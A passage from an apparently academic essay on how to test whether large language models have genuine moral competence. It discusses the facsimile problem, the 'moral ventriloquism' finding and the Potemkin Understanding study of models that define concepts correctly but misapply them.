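Even a model that names the right feature may only be repeating what people have said about similar cases. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities call this the facsimile problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the relevant considerations. Most existing tests measure performance. According to UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed the philosopher Joshua May, one of the researchers, today's models have in effect memorised the internet, including the standard moral problems and what experts say about them.

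One of the several kinds of test their roadmap calls for uses cases that a model is unlikely to have met and that misleadingly resemble something familiar. Their example is an unusual sperm donation within a family. A model that judges by resemblance may object to it for reasons that apply to typical cases of incest. Surface cues here point away from the right answer, so the two views predict different responses.

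Another kind of test changes one detail at a time. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its answer when the party is added and keep it when only the day changes. The 2026 study of distractions made only irrelevant changes, so a model that always gave the same verdict would pass, even though it would fail when a relevant detail changed.

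Haas and colleagues would also vary the wording and format of each question. They cite research in which models gave different and even opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Testers can also argue with a model's answer. It does badly if it abandons a good answer under pressure, or reaches one only after someone has supplied the evidence. (The roadmap also asks for tests suited to different cultures, because people in different places disagree about what is appropriate.)

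These proposals have no results yet, so they favour neither view. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the facsimile problem as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from training. Defenders of the coverage view would reject this distinction, because they think a model that reproduces the right patterns for every relevant change and ignores every irrelevant one has all the understanding there is to have. A broad enough training set could teach a model about surprise parties and Mondays one by one. New cases guard against this only for a time, because published tests can become training data. The sperm donation case, for example, has been in *Nature* since February 2026.

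Later studies have tested some of these ideas, with mixed results. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) challenged individual steps in models' moral arguments. The models usually responded by adding conditions to their position instead of switching sides. If they had only been imitating the surface of moral argument, their reasoning should have collapsed, but on these questions it did not. However, in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), the same models failed tests of whether their verdicts on what an agent should do were coherent with one another. This uneven pattern suggests that the verdicts and the arguments do not come from a single competence. A defender of coverage would expect this pattern if the training text contained many arguments that anticipate objections and fewer sets of related verdicts.

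*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found a similar separation in 13 models. Across dilemmas, the models mostly used the language of the highest stages in a well-known scale of moral development, where people appeal to general principles. Some then chose actions that did not match their justifications. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests, as an inference from correlations, that alignment training taught the models how mature moral reasoning sounds. It also treats their near-identical reasoning across dilemmas as a warning sign. Reasoning should therefore stay the same when only irrelevant details change, but not when the moral problem itself is different. The findings favour the coverage view, and training on a wider range of such language could produce the same fluent justifications without improving the choices.

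### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, measured how often models explain a concept correctly and then misapply it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that did not rhyme, but it identified the mistake when asked about the result.

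Mancoridis and colleagues begin by asking why a short exam can show that a person understands something. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each possible example or definition as valid or invalid. One interpretation, f*, is correct. People could in theory misunderstand a concept in endlessly many ways, as in Kripke's example of "quus", but in practice their mistakes are few and regular. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A small set of questions S can therefore be enough:

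if a person's f agrees with f* on every question in S, then f = f*

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* defines a keystone as a set of questions that a person would answer entirely correctly only if they understood the concept. Such a set works for people only because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A model might answer every question correctly and still misunderstand the concept, which the paper calls potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the legend. If models can do this, exams and moral vignettes that are valid tests for people may not be valid for models.

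The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The table shows how well they used a concept after defining it correctly.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
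| Produce an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The rate for the classification task looks worse than it is because the researchers doubled the share of errors so that guessing would score 1.

They also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and then asked them separately whether it was an example. The models contradicted themselves in about 11 percent of cases overall, ranging from about 2 percent for o3-mini to 32 percent for GPT-4o. A model with a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept would give matching answers, so some failures seem to come from conflicting ideas of the same concept.

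A third method needed no human graders. Each model wrote questions on a topic it had just handled correctly, answered them and graded the answers. It also graded answers it had deliberately made slightly wrong. The models graded incorrectly about 31 percent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call the resulting rate of 0.62 a lower bound, because a model can also overlook its own mistakes. In one case, Claude asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, then disagreed with its own answer.

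One objection is that a correct definition alone is weak evidence of understanding, since teachers also expect students to apply a formula a few times. The researchers therefore looked only at models that had also classified several examples correctly, and these did modestly better on further questions. But they counted a concept as understood only if a model got ten more questions right. A model that answers correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, would meet this standard for only about 35 percent of concepts.

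It is also unclear how people would do, because Mancoridis and colleagues did not give them the same tasks. They argue, with examples, that nobody who understood the concepts would make the models' mistakes, but some of the tasks leave room for disagreement. For the psychological biases, experts judged posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and a reader could define a bias perfectly and still dispute a label. A wrong answer about cousins may come from miscounting generations rather than misunderstanding what a cousin is. And Chi and colleagues' physics students could name a law and still apply it to the wrong problems.

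The results fit accounts that treat understanding as a set of abilities, and they favour the coverage view over the distinct-competence view. Definitions of common concepts appear many times in a model's training text in nearly the same words, while a newly written example may resemble nothing in it. Training that covered definitions well but applications poorly would produce these results. The distinct-competence view is also compatible with them, because it claims that the competence differs from coverage but not that these models had it. That view would be harder to defend if adding applications to the training data removed the errors on every kind of task, including kinds that the new data left out.

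None of the 32 concepts was a moral principle. To run the same test on "do not create a false impression", the company could ask its model to explain the principle and then sort charts into misleading and honest ones. It could also ask the model to change one feature of an honest chart so that it misleads while every figure stays accurate. A model that recites the principle but changes a figure, or only the colour of the bars, would have the same gap between defining a concept and using it. Having people do the same tasks would show how many of the errors are peculiar to the model.
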